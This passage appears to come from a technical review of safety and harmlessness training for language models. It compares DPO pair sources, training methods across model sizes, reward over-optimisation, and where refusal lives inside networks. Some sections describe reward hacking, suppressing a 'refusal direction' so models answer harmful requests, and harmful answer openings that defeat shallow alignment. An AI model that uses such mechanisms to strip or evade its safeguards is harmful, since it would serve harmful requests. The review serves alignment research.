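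|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own best / own worst | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% |
| Best / worst of 11 models | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| Dataset / dataset | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Best / worst of 6 models | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% |
| Larger model / own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-4o / own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% |
| Dataset / own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% |

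Preference pairs made entirely from a model's own answers gave the lowest attack success in all six models. A second experiment, with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, led to the same conclusion. With 100 test prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. The gap between the first row and the last three is far too large to be chance.

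The row for the original dataset shows another test of fixed pairs on different base models, this time with the same SFT for every model. Attack success ranged from 4% to 41%. Even the two versions of Mistral, which have the same size and developer, differed by 21 points. The Qwen models remained the least safe even when they trained on their own answers, so changing the source of the pairs didn't remove the differences between families.

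Wang and colleagues emphasise that a stronger model's answers make poor chosen answers for a weaker one, but their table suggests that the teacher's strength isn't the main problem. Using the dataset's own chosen answers did just as badly, and was the worst option for Llama 3.1. The last row and the dataset row differ only in their rejected answers, and replacing the dataset's with the model's own raised attack success by 27 to 37 points in every model. The failures seem to come more from how the answers are paired than from who wrote the chosen one.

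The ranking depends on how harm is measured, which is another reason for caution. In one example from the paper, a prompt asks for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. A Llama 2 model trained on mixed pairs describes what such a script should do but writes no code, and GPT-4o still gives it the worst grade. A cruder measure, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, gives a different ranking, with the pool of 11 models best or tied for best in all six cases. After training on its own answers, Mistral v0.3 used no refusal phrase 68% of the time but received the worst grade only 3% of the time, so most of its answers must have fallen between a standard refusal and full compliance. The study didn't measure false refusals.

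The problem did not show up in general benchmarks. For each base model, the average over five tests of knowledge and common sense varied by no more than two points across the sources of pairs. However, these scores come from separate models trained on 10,000 general prompts, so they don't show whether the safety-trained models kept their abilities. There was also one large drop on a single test, MMLU, where Mistral v0.3 scored 37% when trained with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, compared with 47% when trained on the original dataset. A gain on a test of truthfulness offset most of this drop in the average.

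### How a difference in style could stop the learning

When different models write the two answers in a pair, the answers differ in style as well as harmfulness. GPT-4o, for example, may write longer sentences, use different headings or use certain words more often. Wang and colleagues propose that the policy learns to recognise these differences, which is enough to lower the loss, and never learns to judge harm. They call this reward hacking, meaning the model scores well without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

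The DPO loss shows how this could work, because a pair's weight in training, $\sigma(-m)$, shrinks from 0.5 as its margin $m$ grows. Suppose that the model makes GPT-4o's style more likely and its own style less likely, and that this alone produces a margin of 5:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(5) \approx 0.0067, \qquad \text{weight} = \sigma(-5) \approx 0.0067$$

The pair now has about one seventy-fifth of its original influence, even if the model has learned nothing about harm. A preference for GPT-4o's style doesn't help the model decide whether to refuse a harmful request, because the model can write either a refusal or a harmful answer in that style.

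The training curves fit this account, and they show that the dataset with the lower loss can be the worse one. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high when the model itself wrote both the chosen and rejected answers.

But early saturation can't explain every failure with mixed pairs. Manacá's second attempt also used the model's own answers as the rejected ones. Its average margin of 1.03 corresponds to a weight of about 0.26, so a typical pair still had about half its original influence when training ended.

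### Does separability show that style is the cause?

To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but when both answers in a pair came from a single model, the scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped. They then plotted the classifier's loss against attack success for all the models and data sources. Attack success was high where chosen and rejected answers were very easy to tell apart, lowest where the difficulty was moderate, and somewhat higher again where they were hard to tell apart.

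This correlation comes from a small number of data sources and doesn't establish that style caused the failures. A linear classifier could also separate the answers by their content, since a refusal looks very different from instructions for a crime. Hu and colleagues found that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations could tell harmful from harmless questions almost perfectly, even in the early layers. The answers could therefore be easy to separate because the safety signal is clear or because it is superficial.

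The researchers also tried removing three possible cues from the pairs that combined the dataset's chosen answers with the model's own. Attack success was 51% before any change, 49% after they matched the answers' lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they matched how relevant the answers were to the prompt. None of these cues can explain much of the problem on its own. If the model is exploiting a difference in style, nobody has identified it.

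Mislabelled pairs are another possible cause. In the three worst rows of the table, the model's own answer was always the rejected one, whether or not it was harmful. These models had already received safety training during SFT, so some of their own answers were presumably good refusals, which DPO would then have taught them to avoid. If a reward model ranks the answers instead, it can choose a good refusal.

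Label errors can remove much of the benefit of preference training. Liu and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels on some of their pairs before training Pythia. With correct labels, plain DPO lowered its violation rate from 73% to 57%. With 30% of the pairs swapped, the rate fell only to 69%, a loss of about three quarters of the improvement. Wang and colleagues describe versions of their experiment in which a reward model re-ranks the answers from GPT-4o or a larger model against the model's own. These would help separate the effect of bad labels from that of differences in style, but the full table of safety results doesn't include them.

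Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence that pairs can be too easy to fit, because they compared pairs from a single dataset. They estimated how much a prompt reduces a model's uncertainty about an answer:

$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

$H(y)$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt, and $H(y \mid x)$ is its average uncertainty with the prompt. The researchers split their pairs in half by how much the two answers differed in $I$, and trained separate models on each half. The pairs with larger differences produced larger margins during training but less safe models. For Mistral, the difference in safety was 1.3 points on StrongREJECT and 4 points on the harmful prompts in XSTest.

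These effects are in the predicted direction but far smaller than the differences Wang and colleagues reported. The measure $I$ also depends on the model, so a dataset balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another. Zhao and colleagues say such data often transfers poorly, but they didn't test this by training one model on pairs balanced for another.

### When a model's own pairs fail

Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Razin and colleagues, who found that training on a model's own answers made Gemma and Llama 3 refuse less. The results probably differ because the pairs contained different kinds of answers. Razin and colleagues' models already refused so often that most pairs held two refusals, which carry almost no information about harm. Wang and colleagues used models that complied more often and paired the best and worst of several answers, which would more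 often match a refusal with a harmful answer.

Self-generated data therefore seems useful when the answers in each pair differ in harmfulness but not in style. A model that always refuses or always complies can't produce such pairs, and a weak model may also write faulty answers, as in the attempt at Constitutional AI with Llama 3 8B. For such models, pairs from a single other model may be a better choice. This would explain why the pairs that Hu and colleagues borrowed from Llama 2 worked well on other families, and why the dataset's original pairs worked much better than mixed ones in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Those original pairs also came from related models, all derived from the early chatbot Alpaca.

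### Does a reward model need the same base as the policy?

Developers still need to score a model's own answers, and they often use a reward model that somebody else trained. Christian and colleagues showed that reward models built on different base models can score the same words differently, even after identical training. This doesn't mean that a developer must train a new reward model for every new policy.

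Wang and colleagues trained policies from three model families and don't mention matching the reward model to each one. Most of the policies therefore probably learned from a reward model with a different base, yet all six did best when trained on pairs of their own answers ranked by that reward model. For this purpose, a reward model only has to put a few answers to the same prompt in roughly the right order, and a bias shared by both answers in a pair cancels out.

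RLHF is more demanding than ranking pairs for DPO because it can expose weaknesses in a reward model that ranking a few answers would not. Bai and colleagues trained much smaller policies against a 52-billion-parameter preference model, so the two don't need to be the same size. But their policies and preference models came from the same family, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a reward model from another family would work as well. Wang and colleagues also didn't compare a matched reward model with an unmatched one for the same policy. It is still unclear whether the reward model and policy need to share a base for harmlessness training, but the case for a shared base is stronger in RLHF than in ranking pairs for DPO.

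### Using a small trained model to make a larger one safer

A developer can also transfer the result of safety training without transferring the pairs. Emulated fine-tuning, a method from 2023, takes the change that training made to a small model and adds it to a larger model that has had no such training:

$$\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x) + \big[\log \pi_{\text{small}}^{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{small}}^{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\big] - \log Z(x)$$

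The term in brackets is the same log-ratio that DPO uses as a score, and $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. In practice, the developer applies the change one token at a time as the large model generates text, so all three models must share a token vocabulary and run together.

This might not be enough if the large model starts out very likely to comply, since it gets only the same relative change as the small model. The small model also has to recognise the harm. If it misses a euphemism that the large model understands, its training doesn't make the large model more likely to refuse.

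Aligner, a method from 2024, avoids the need for a shared vocabulary by training a small model to rewrite another model's answers. Safety classifiers are simpler still, since they only decide whether to block a prompt or an answer. The classifier that Meta used to screen the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 has only 8 billion parameters, so a small model can make a much larger one safer. But the classifier doesn't change the large model itself, so anyone who has the large model's weights can run it without the classifier.

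## Does the best training method at one size stay best at another?

Developers often compare training methods on a small model, where runs take less compute, and then use the best method on a large one. This works only if the ranking stays the same as models grow. A search for studies that compared standard methods on refusal data at several sizes of one model family found only studies that partly fit, so much of the evidence comes from summarisation and school mathematics. Rankings change in these studies, but tuning, scoring and the choice of base model seem to change them as easily as size does.

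### How IPO, KTO and SimPO change DPO

DPO's loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is how much the chosen answer's log-probability has gained on the rejected one's since training began. This loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so DPO always has some incentive to widen the gap. IPO (identity preference optimisation) sets a target instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

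With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, and IPO pulls a pair back if it goes further. This limits how far the policy drifts, but it could also stop harmlessness training too early. If a harmful answer starts out 1,000 times as likely as the refusal, as in the earlier example, it is still more likely when the gain reaches 5 and the IPO loss falls to zero. A model that rarely refuses would therefore need a smaller $\beta$ than one that often refuses.

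KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) doesn't need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, label each answer as desirable or undesirable and use these losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{desirable}} = \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{undesirable}} = \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big]$$

Here $r$ is the change in the answer's log-probability since training began, and $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving undesirable ones more weight for tasks such as preventing toxicity. Because the logistic function is flat at both ends, an answer has almost no effect on KTO training when its $r$ is far above or below $z_0$. This protects the model from some mislabelled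 examples, but the model may also learn too little from difficult ones.

*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer should win. Dividing by length could matter a lot for refusals, which are often much shorter than the harmful answers they replace. Suppose DPO lowers the log-probability of every token in a 300-token harmful answer by only 0.1. The answer's total log-probability falls by 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gives a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.05, even if the refusal is no more likely than before. At the same $\beta$, this change would add only 0.01 to SimPO's margin. In the experiments in *SimPO*,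 a version without the division learned poorly from pairs whose chosen answer was shorter.

Removing the reference model also changes what the training rewards. DPO rewards an increase in the refusal's likelihood relative to the harmful answer's, whereas SimPO requires the refusal to be more likely per token than the harmful answer. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that DPO's ranking of two answers often disagrees with the ranking by likelihood. For example, DPO greatly increased the likelihood of Manacá's refusals relative to harmful answers, but the model still complied with harmful requests. SimPO might suit such a model better, but its loss has no term that keeps the policy close to the starting model.

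### When the reward rises and quality falls

When a policy exploits weaknesses in its reward model, its reward can keep rising while people would judge its answers to be getting worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, then optimised policies against the proxies. Under reinforcement learning, the true score $R$ followed this curve:

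$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The true score rises as the policy moves away from its starting point, peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls. Larger reward models had about the same $a$ but a smaller $b$, so policies could train for longer and reach a higher peak. With made-up numbers, if $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 10.3$ and raises the best true score from 1.8 to 3.1. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

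Policy size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher true score and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly identical. This supports Bai and colleagues' finding that larger preference models are harder to exploit. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the prompts were general instructions, not attempts to get harmful answers.

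DPO has no separate reward model, but it can also over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested seven values of $\beta$ for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the margin between two responses once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. With weak penalties on drift (low $\beta$), models typically did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse.

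The 1B model drifted furthest under the same settings and began to over-optimise almost immediately with all three methods. The 6.9B model was more resistant to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO. The researchers report similar trends with Gemma 2 2B and with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but they compared model sizes on the summarisation task.

The apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size made little difference, may come from how DPO works. DPO uses the policy's own log-ratios as the reward, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model. The 1B Pythia may have over-optimised early for the same reason that policies trained against small reward models do. If so, over-optimisation in both studies depends on the size of the model that scores the answers, and a developer could train a small policy safely by using a large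 separate reward model. Neither study tested this explanation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) still cites these two papers for how over-optimisation changes with language model size.

The Pythia experiments also suggest that the best method may depend on size. Small models drifted more, so removing the reference model might harm them more. They also relied more on answer length, which predicted the log-ratios on new answers much better in the 1B model than in the two larger ones. Dividing by length might therefore help small models most. SimPO makes both changes, so these results don't show whether it should do better or worse on a small model.

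### Eight methods from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the most direct comparison of methods across sizes. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters in about 240 runs, using the same code for every method. The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models wrote the answers for the preference pairs themselves, while SFT used the dataset's solutions.

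The table gives accuracy on 1,319 test problems. The main scoring rule counts a correct answer only if it is in the required format. The last column uses a looser rule that looks for the number anywhere in the output. SGRPO is a form of online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and learns from their scores.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, looser scoring |
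|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | Not reported |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | Not run | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run | Not run | Not run |

Among the offline methods, which train on a fixed dataset, SimPO was worst at 1.5B and best at 7B, and SFT went from best to worst. SGRPO was slightly behind most offline methods at 0.5B but ahead of all of them at 1.5B. Li suggests that the 1.5B model got enough problems right for its own answers to be useful training material. (Two other forms of online reinforcement learning, not shown here, did much worse than SGRPO.)

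Li also trained plain DPO and 19 other preference methods at 1.5B, five times each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and uses no reference model, averaged 53.9%, but no method was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. Only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

This rules out very large improvements over DPO, but not moderate ones. Li states that five runs per method were enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, which can't be right if ORPO's four-point lead failed the test. Because of a bug, changing the random seed between runs didn't change the order of the training data, and Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in their accuracy.

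### How much of the reversal is about size?

SimPO rises to first place at 7B only under the stricter scoring rule. Under the looser rule, it ranks behind DPO, IPO and KTO at 7B, and behind the other methods Li scored this way at 1.5B and 3B. Li acknowledges that SimPO's advantage at 7B was in formatting. SimPO's lower score under the looser rule is odd, but it could happen if the model wrote other numbers after its answer.

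The 3B scores are of little use for the same reason. Before training, the 3B model got 62.9% of the problems right under the looser rule and 10.7% under the strict one. After SFT, DPO or SimPO, it got 41 to 44% under the looser rule. Formatting explains some, but less than half, of the large jump from 3B to 7B, since scores for these three methods still rose by 36 to 42 points between the two sizes under the looser rule.

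The 7B models were also the only ones trained solely with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train small added matrices. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li trained the 3B model with LoRA and with full training, and the scores differed by less than two points. But SimPO scored exactly 6.90% both ways, which may be a copying error, and Li did not run full training on any 7B model.

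Many results effectively come from a single run. After fixing the seed bug, Li retrained the offline methods three times at 1.5B, but only once or twice at 3B and not at all at 7B. Two DPO runs at 3B scored 16.5% and 12.4%, so a two-point lead at 7B could easily be noise.

SimPO's settings may explain its poor results on small models. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so a pair reaches the required margin only when:

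$$\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) \geq \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 5$$

Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so the tokens of the rejected answer would need an average probability below about 0.7%. Few pairs are likely to meet that condition, so training keeps updating the policy on almost every pair at nearly full strength, with no reference model to limit how far the policy moves. The lack of a reference model can't be the whole explanation, since ORPO had the highest average at 1.5B without one.

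The learning rate was also the same for every method and size. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO does, and they recommend lower rates for smaller models. A method's rank can therefore change between sizes just because the shared rate suits it better at one size than at another.

The evidence for SFT's decline is stronger, because SFT comes last at 7B under both scoring rules. But SFT was trained on different answers from the preference methods. The dataset's solutions may have taught the 1.5B model a lot and the 7B model, which already solved three quarters of the problems, very little. SFT's decline may therefore be due more to a change in which data helps than to a change in which loss works best.

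For harmlessness research, Li's study supports a warning against choosing a method from small pilot runs alone, but it isn't enough evidence to prefer SimPO for models of 7 billion parameters or more. A similar scoring problem could easily arise with refusals, since a method that teaches stock refusal phrases would score well under a judge that checks for those phrases, whatever else the answers contain. General benchmarks wouldn't be enough to choose a method either. At 1.5B, five methods that differed by 19 points on GSM8K differed by only half a point on a harder mathematics test and on tests of general reasoning.

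### Size sweeps with some harmlessness data

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared methods over a wider range of sizes, using a mixture of preference data that included Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and first-generation Llama models with 7 to 30 billion. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the answers SFT would have used as targets. It judged helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together, so the results can't show which method was best for harmlessness alone.

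Up to 7 billion parameters, preference training added almost nothing to SFT. At 13 billion and above, DPO and a simplified offline version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) did significantly better than SLiC and a method that trains with labels for good and bad answers. The simplified PPO matched DPO in every model except the 30B Llama, where it did worse. A pilot on 7B models would have missed both the advantage of these two methods over the others and the gap between them at 30B.

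KTO and DPO performed similarly at all sizes when SFT came first. Without SFT, KTO was significantly better than DPO in the 7B and 30B Llama models, while the two didn't differ significantly in any Pythia model. The researchers thought a model might need a minimum capacity for the difference to appear. But the largest Pythia has more parameters than the 7B Llama, so parameter count can't explain why only the Llama models showed it. The Llama models may have been better pretrained.

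Online training seems to keep its advantage over offline training as the policy grows, according to *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared IPO on a fixed dataset with IPO on pairs that the policy generated during training and a preference model labelled. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, including Anthropic's harmlessness data, though the gap there was smaller than on summarisation or helpfulness. Offline training did improve when its pairs were closer to the starting policy's own answers, which is consistent with the strong results for self-generated pairs.

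### Comparisons on refusal

The closest match to a multi-size comparison on refusal uses reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, compared several kinds of SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs no pairs. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from them about safety. With a score that only marks answers as safe or unsafe, the probability that a group of $G$ answers contains both kinds is:

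$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

GRPO learns by comparing sampled answers to the same prompt, so a group of answers is useful only if it contains both safe and unsafe ones. If a model answers safely 20% of the time, 83% of groups of eight will be useful. If it answers safely 1% of the time, only 8% will be. GRPO should therefore rank much lower among training methods on a base model that almost never refuses, whatever its size.

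Each cell in the table gives the average violation rate on three sets of harmful prompts, then the false refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts. STAR-1 is an existing safety dataset, and ThinkSafe trains each model on its own safe answers.

| Model | Before training | SFT on STAR-1 | SFT with ThinkSafe | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30% / 1% | 25% / 7% | 6% / 3% | 33% / 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26% / 0% | 18% / 7% | 6% / 1% | 20% / 2% |
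| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 58% / 1% | 50% / 2% | 39% / 0% | 31% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 52% / 0% | 14% / 12% | 25% / 2% | 13% / 26% |

The three methods ranked in the same order by violation rate in both Qwen3 models. GRPO had the highest violation rate in those models but the lowest in both DeepSeek models, so its rank depended on model family, not size. In the 8B DeepSeek model, however, its violation rate was only slightly lower than STAR-1's, and it wrongly refused a quarter of the harmless prompts.

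These comparisons are limited because the two Qwen3 sizes differ only by a factor of two and the methods used different training data. GRPO's poor result on the 4B model comes entirely from one set of prompts, StrongREJECT, where its violation rate rose from 8% to 32%. The paper also proposes its own method, which adds safe example answers to GRPO, and it beat the alternatives at all five Qwen3 sizes tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. That is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't show how DPO, PPO and KTO would rank at those sizes. The paper reports DPO only at 8B, where it did slightly worse than GRPO.

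Other safety comparisons vary the model but not its size. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares SFT with ORPO on models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO had a lower violation rate than SFT on StrongREJECT (1% against 34%) and refused fewer harmless prompts on XSTest (34% against 60%). ORPO also did much better than SFT on StrongREJECT in Gemma 2, but it still refused about a third of harmless prompts in all three families. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) found DPO better than SFT for harmlessness, whether training started from a pretrained or an instruction-tuned model.

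The order among preference methods is less stable. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), KTO, ORPO and SimPO scored within one point of each other on one model, but on another KTO was clearly the safest of the three and also beat DPO. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) reports the opposite order for KTO and DPO. On a test set unlike the training data, DPO had a safety score of about 0.91, PPO 0.86 and KTO 0.79.

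The SFT before preference training can also change how the methods rank. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), DPO reached a safety rate of only 55.4% when it started from a model trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unlike the preference data. The researchers then gave the model SFT on the safety data and ran repeated rounds of DPO on new pairs that the model wrote and a reward model labeled. This made the model about as safe as PPO did.

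## Is refusal built the same way in different architectures?

When researchers compared training methods, the ranking often depended on the base model, possibly because the same training changes different parts of different networks. Researchers can check this by measuring a network's internal activity or altering parts of it, and they have mostly done so in dense transformers.

A transformer is a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads the list and adds to the values in it. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Each list can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space, so researchers can look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a behaviour such as refusing.

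### One direction or several?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in each model's internal activity by subtracting its average on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. When they pushed a model's activity along this direction, the model refused harmless instructions too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they suppressed the direction, models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

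The result held in all 13 chat models the researchers tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The paper classifies the Gemma and Llama models as trained with preference optimisation, and the Qwen and Yi models as having learned safety from fine-tuning alone. The researchers had to find the direction separately in each model, so the models share a kind of structure rather than a particular set of numbers.

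The direction also mattered more in some model families than in others. With it removed, Llama 2 7B answered 80% of a set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message), but only 23% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, which answered 75% without it and 79% with it. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the prompts didn't fully explain this difference, so the two families may respond to such instructions differently.

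Later work found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of these results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025, a different paper from the one on balanced DPO) found one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing, so a model can still register a request as harmful after an attack has stopped it from refusing.

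*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, unclear requests and tasks the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to the rest. But pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core set of internal features that all refusals share, with other features shaping the style of each kind. If so, a single direction is a good approximation for controlling how often a model refuses, though it leaves out much of what goes into a refusal.

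### How far into the answer does the training reach?

Harmlessness training can also be shallow, mainly changing the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied this by comparing the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma began with "I am unable" 97% of the time.

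Making the base models start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the violation rate from 69% to 2% in Llama and from 85% to 1% in Gemma. Both models had evidently learned in pretraining that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. Harmlessness training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

Qi and colleagues measured how much the next-token predictions of base and safety-trained models differed at each token of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The trained models also recovered poorly from harmful openings, and their violation rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

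The researchers blamed the training data. People who write SFT answers don't naturally write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, a policy that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so it gets almost no penalty for continuing one.

DPO is a little different because the rejected answer is usually a complete harmful one, so the loss covers its later tokens too. But the loss depends only on the total change in log-probability. If training lowers the log-probability of each of the first three tokens by 10, then with $\beta = 0.1$ those tokens alone produce a margin of 3. The pair's weight in training falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, even if the log-probabilities of the later tokens haven't changed.

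*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that DPO reaches further than that. The paper measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 harmful answers in three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after DPO with a staged curriculum. The paper describes the curriculum's effect as deeper, but total suppression also roughly tripled, so the curriculum seems to have strengthened suppression throughout the answers without shifting much of it towards later tokens.

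A model whose safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer may also recognise harm later in the answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harmfulness becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and is weak in the words of the answer itself.

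### Which parts of a dense model change?

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights that produce refusal. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had received the safety training under study. The researchers copied some of that model's weights into the other and counted how many harmful requests the combined model refused.

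The models in the first pair are built on Qwen and have 28 layers each, and those in the second are built on Llama 3.1 and have 32. The table gives refusals out of 30 on three sets of harmful prompts (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order). The researchers kept only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

| Transplanted weights | Qwen-based pair | Llama pair |
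|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All feed-forward weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| First half of the network | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the network | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Feed-forward weights in layers 8–11 only | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |

Transplanting feed-forward weights carried over far more refusal than transplanting attention weights in both model pairs. In a larger test on the Qwen-based pair, the model refused 61 of 100 prompts with transplanted feed-forward weights and 8 with transplanted attention weights. Some of this difference may reflect the number of weights transplanted, since both architectures have more than four times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights. Feed-forward weights also carried over more false refusals. In the larger test, the model that received them refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained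 model also wrongly refused, compared with 2 for attention weights.

The evidence for a particular depth is weaker. Zong and colleagues also added feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, each time choosing the block that helped most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which they treat as a consistent location. But in the Llama pair this block produced at most 2 refusals out of 30. On SGXSTest no single block produced any, so a tie-break based on other safe answers must have decided the order. The pairs also differ in which half of the network matters. In the Llama pair nearly all the effect came from the first half, while in the Qwen-based pair the second half did at least as well.

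Both pairs are about the same size, so the study can't show which layers to examine in a larger model. In an 80-layer network, the equivalent of layers 8 to 11 might be the same layers or ones two to three times as deep. The training methods also limit the findings, because the paper doesn't describe either safety-trained model as a product of preference training. It describes the safety-trained Llama model as a fine-tune of Meta's instruction-tuned release. If the other model in that pair was the pretrained one, the transplanted weights carried general assistant training as well as safety training.

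### SafeEvo: refusal circuits before and after training

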